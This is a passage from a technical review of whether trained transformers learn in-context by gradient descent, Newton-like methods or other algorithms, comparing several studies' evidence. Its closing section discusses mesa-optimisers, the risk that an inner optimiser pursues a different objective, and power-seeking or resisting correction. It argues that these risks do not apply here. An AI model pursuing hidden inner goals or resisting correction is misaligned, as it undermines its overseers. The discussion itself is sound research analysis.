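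They compared this progress with plain gradient descent and with iterative Newton, a method that builds up the inverse of the prompt's sample covariance $S$. It starts from a matrix $M$ proportional to $S$, repeats the update

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M$$

and predicts with the weights $Mb$. (The Newton step discussed earlier uses the exact inverse, so it needs only one step.) In a direction where $S$ has eigenvalue $s$ and $M$ has eigenvalue $m$, the remaining fraction of the error is $1 - ms$, and each iteration squares it. If 99% of the error remains at the start, ten iterations reduce it to $0.99^{1024}$, or about 0.003%. Gradient descent multiplies the error by the same factor every time, so at 1% per step it takes 1,024 steps to get there.

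For each layer, Fu and colleagues looked for the number of iterations whose errors had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's. The table gives the best matches from their heat maps, which include gradient descent only after 1 step and after multiples of 50 steps.

| Layer | Newton iterations | Similarity | Gradient steps | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 50 | 0.905 |
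| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | about 200 | 0.974 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 900 or more | 0.986 |
| 12 | 21 | 0.994 | about 1,250 | 0.987 |

Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rises by about three per layer, whereas the matching number of gradient descent steps grows roughly exponentially. The last layers add little because the model has almost reached the least-squares solution. In the later layers, the similarity scores are nearly the same for both methods, so the evidence for Newton's method comes mainly from how the matching number of steps grows with depth.

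An LSTM trained in the same way served as a control. A readout from the first of its ten layers predicted as well as the whole network, so fitting readouts does not make predictions improve steadily across layers in every architecture. BFGS, which estimates the inverse from successive gradients, also improved as quickly as the transformer. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

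They reported that conjugate gradient converges more slowly than the transformer. That comparison is doubtful. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient solves any 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps, but its similarity to the transformer still changes up to step 40.

In a further experiment, half of the input directions had variance 100 and half had variance 1, and the axes were randomly rotated for each prompt. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. A fixed preconditioner cannot explain this result, so the model must adjust to the covariance of each prompt. Averaged over all rotations, the input covariance is a multiple of the identity. By symmetry, the best fixed preconditioner for a single layer is also a multiple of the identity, which would not correct for the unequal variances.

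The isotropic prompts were harder than they sound, because the sample covariance of 40 examples in 20 dimensions has a condition number of about 34 even when the inputs are isotropic. With around 20 examples, the condition number is far higher. This is probably part of why the match was 21 iterations in both experiments.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations. By this construction, a 12-layer model can run only four iterations, but the trained model's predictions match those of 21 iterations. The trained model must therefore compute its answer in some other way.

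### The same rate as GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues had proposed that deep models run GD++. A short calculation suggests that the two descriptions imply nearly the same rate, even though they sound like rival accounts.

In a direction where the sample variance is a fraction $u$ of the largest, Newton's method started from a multiple of $S$ leaves about $(1 - u^2)^{2^k}$ of the error after $k$ iterations, so it has largely fitted every direction with $u$ above $2^{-k/2}$. Gradient descent leaves about $(1-u)^t$ after $t$ steps, so it has largely fitted those with $u$ above $1/t$. Therefore $k$ Newton iterations are roughly equivalent to $2^{k/2}$ gradient steps. That gives 128 steps for 14 iterations, 1,024 for 20 and 1,448 for 21, which agrees reasonably well with the table.

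Three iterations per layer thus multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by about 2.8. In the earlier GD++ example, each layer shrank the largest variance by a factor of 2.25 and hardly changed the smallest, which is equivalent to multiplying the number of gradient steps by up to 2.25. If Fu and colleagues had compared a stack of such layers with Newton's method, they would have found that each layer matched about 2.3 iterations.

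The two accounts therefore don't contradict each other. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that GD++ converges at a second-order rate, and Fu and colleagues cite that result to support their own claim. The lower bounds that Fu and colleagues cite against gradient methods apply to algorithms that only evaluate gradients of a fixed loss, so they don't cover GD++, which changes the data between steps.

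Comparing a model's predictions with an algorithm's cannot show which mechanism the model uses, but probing its hidden states might. After many GD++ layers, the hidden states of the examples should contain inputs with about equal variance in all directions. In the construction of Fu and colleagues, they instead contain $Mx_j$, which varies most in the directions where the original inputs varied least.

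### How depth and noise change the match

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues found that no single algorithm fits trained transformers of every size. Small models behaved like gradient descent. As depth and label noise varied, the best match shifted among gradient descent, ridge regression and exact least squares. Very wide and deep models converged to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected error for the training distribution.

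These algorithms are closely related. For normally distributed data, the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression, or least squares if there is no noise. Gradient descent also resembles ridge regression if it stops early. In a typical prompt with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the sample variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. With a noise variance of 1, ridge regression keeps 77% of the least-squares fit in the weakest direction and 99% in the strongest. After 57 steps of size 0.3, gradient descent reaches 77% and 100%. A model whose predictions match ridge regression may therefore have computed them by gradient descent.

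Akyürek and colleagues also reported preliminary evidence from trained probes that late layers encode weight vectors and moment matrices (averages of products, such as $S$) in a nonlinear form. A nonlinear probe could do part of the regression itself, so the result shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it.

### Language models: the case for implicit fine-tuning

Unlike the regression models, which were trained only on regression prompts, language models are trained on ordinary text and develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt without being explicitly trained to do so. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun et al., 2022) argues that this ability is a form of implicit fine-tuning, in which the examples affect the model as a gradient update to its weights would.

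Their derivation drops the softmax. Attention to the example tokens $x'_i$ then adds the following term to the output that the model would give without examples, where $q$ is the query vector:

$$\sum_i \left(W_V x'_i\right)\left(W_K x'_i\right)^\top q .$$

A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of terms, each the product of an error signal and an input, so they interpret the value vectors $W_V x'_i$ as "meta-gradients". But the formula holds for any $W_V$ and $W_K$, including random ones, much as any matrix counts as a preconditioner. The value vectors would be gradients only if they matched the error signals of some loss, and the derivation does not specify a loss.

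The argument therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned its key and value matrices for one pass on the same examples in the same order. They compared the changes each procedure caused, relative to the model without examples.

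| Measure | 1.3B | 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also achieves | 86% | 89% | none given |
| Cosine similarity of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0, random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355, before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0, random weights |

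The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smaller model answered 75.5% of all questions correctly on average with examples in the prompt, and even an unrelated method with that accuracy might reproduce many of the corrections. On SST2, a sentiment task, the share of corrections reproduced was 92% and the overall accuracy was 93%. Examples in the prompt also helped more than fine-tuning, raising the smaller model's average accuracy from 55% to 75.5%, compared with 64% for fine-tuning.

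Dai and colleagues also added a momentum term to attention, by analogy with gradient descent with momentum. Average accuracy in a small language model rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. This is only weak support for their account, because the term gives recent tokens more weight and could help for that reason alone.

### Untrained models score as well

A random change is an easy baseline to beat. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which could not have learned to learn from examples. On the five tasks with reported results for both models, the changes in attention output had an average similarity of 0.086 in the trained model and 0.088 in the untrained one. For changes in attention scores, similarity was higher on average in the trained model (0.22 compared with 0.15), but not on every task.

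Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original measure of attention output. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting, which leaves a shared component in both differences. If two unrelated random changes are each $\sqrt3$ times as long as the original vector, this measure gives them a similarity of 0.25. Without the scaling, the average similarity for the 1.3B model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

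Deutch and colleagues also raise a structural objection. When a transformer reads a prompt, each layer's output depends only on the layers below it, but in fine-tuning, each layer's gradient also depends on the layers above. They tried a variant that updates each layer using only a prediction read from that layer, and the similarity of attention outputs rose to 0.167. They caution that part of the gain may come from this variant's much larger updates.

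Their results count against the idea that a prompt imitates gradient descent on the language model itself. The regression studies test a different claim, that the forward pass takes gradient steps on a small inner model such as $w^\top x$. Deutch and colleagues point out that "gradient descent" means different things in the two literatures, and their measures do not test for a small inner model.

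### Order, sparsity and longer fine-tuning

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue against both versions. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples from four classification tasks and compared its outputs with those of fine-tuned copies. Because nobody knows where an inner model would be, they fine-tuned either the whole network or only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer.

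Researchers compared a prompted model with a fine-tuned one on accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. The two models' results differed more from each other than the prompted model's results did when its examples were reordered. Accuracy was between 36% and 49% after fine-tuning on eight examples, and reached 65% to 75% only with 512.

This shows that prompting and ordinary fine-tuning behave differently, but it is a poor test of whether the model takes a few implicit gradient steps. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, long enough to overfit eight examples, whereas a forward pass could fit perhaps one step per layer. They also acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights that might hold an inner model.

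Shen and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that full-batch gradient descent gives the same result for any order of the examples, while LLaMA's predictions change with the order. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent on one example at a time also depends on order, and that Dai and colleagues had used this version. Shen and colleagues did test sequential updates, and the prompted model was still more sensitive to order than the fine-tuned one.

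A causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones, weakens the argument further. In a masked stack of linear attention layers, the first layer computes each example's residual from that example and earlier ones only. The second layer combines these residuals, so the prediction depends on order even if every layer takes gradient steps.

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. Scaled to LLaMA's dimensions, the construction would have more than 99.99% zeros in $W_K$ and $W_Q$, while LLaMA has far fewer entries near zero. But $W_K$ and $W_Q$ can be dense even when their product KQ is almost all zeros, and KQ can also be dense when the embeddings are learned.

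The same problem affects their observation about GPT-J, another language model. Its weights kept changing during training while its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same, but weights can change without changing the algorithm they implement.

Both sides therefore relied on measures that could not identify the algorithm. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), a study of regression by pretrained language models, still called the question "a topic of debate".

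### Replacing internal states in a pretrained model

More recent work tests candidate algorithms by intervening in the model. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026; a different group from the 2022 paper) gave 12 language models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits visible symbols. They varied the randomness and the number of symbols across 75 settings. The candidates included gradient descent and ridge regression, each used to fit a map from the last few symbols to the next one, and spectral methods, which use statistics of pairs and triples of symbols. No single candidate matched the language models in every setting.

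They then examined the hidden states of Qwen-3-1.7B. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to recover the intermediate result that a candidate algorithm would have at that point. They also used patching, which replaces this information with its counterpart from a different sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly, as it should if the model uses the information.

Probing and patching often disagreed. In a setting with slow state changes and noisy symbols, the probes easily recovered statistics of symbol pairs, but patching those statistics had almost no effect. In the first three layers, the probes recovered the correct estimate of the hidden state, but the predictions did not change to match it even when Dai, Gao and colleagues replaced the entire hidden vector at the probed position. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probes succeeded but patching failed entirely.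 These results are a strong reason to distrust conclusions drawn from probes alone, including those about regression.

Patching worked best for the predictors based on the last few symbols. Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations that use a limited window and resemble gradient descent. The evidence is stronger for the window than for gradient descent, because their interventions do not distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression, which belongs to the same class of predictors.

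They could compare weights directly only in a small one-layer transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model. Its output map was almost identical to the theoretical one, but such a model can store the statistics of its one data source, so it doesn't need to learn from the prompt, whether by gradient steps or another method.

### Whether a regression layer is a mesa-optimiser

A mesa-optimiser is a learned model that itself runs an optimisation. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in a 2019 paper on risks from learned optimisation. They worried that the inner optimisation might pursue a different objective from the one used in training.

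Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that their trained transformers become mesa-optimisers because they fit a model by gradient descent in the forward pass. They also hypothesised that in-context learning in language models works in a similar way, but expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Von Oswald later agreed that the claim to understand the mechanism holds only for attention-only models on the simple problems in the paper.

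Whether the label fits depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues require a system to search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A linear attention layer computes $b^\top A x_q$ without comparing candidate weight vectors, and it has no separate, replaceable part that represents the squared error.

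A first step that reduced the absolute error instead would have to use only the sign of each label. In the earlier worked example, this would change the average from $(6, 2)$ to $(2, 1/3)$. No setting of the layer's weights computes this sign-based average for every prompt.

One can reply that ordinary training code often has a fixed loss too, and people still call it an optimiser. The description also leads to testable predictions about looped models, which keep reducing the error over further passes. The label is reasonable on this looser definition, provided it means gradient descent on one built-in loss.

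Even then, we can infer little about goals from it. The inner loss measures how well a linear function fits the labels in one prompt. It does not depend on anything that happens after the model answers, so the usual arguments that an optimiser would seek power or resist correction do not apply.

A single layer also does not robustly minimize error. In the earlier example with swapped input variances, the stored step did much worse than predicting zero. A system that searched for weights with low error would have rejected that step, but the layer has no mechanism for checking whether the step reduces error.
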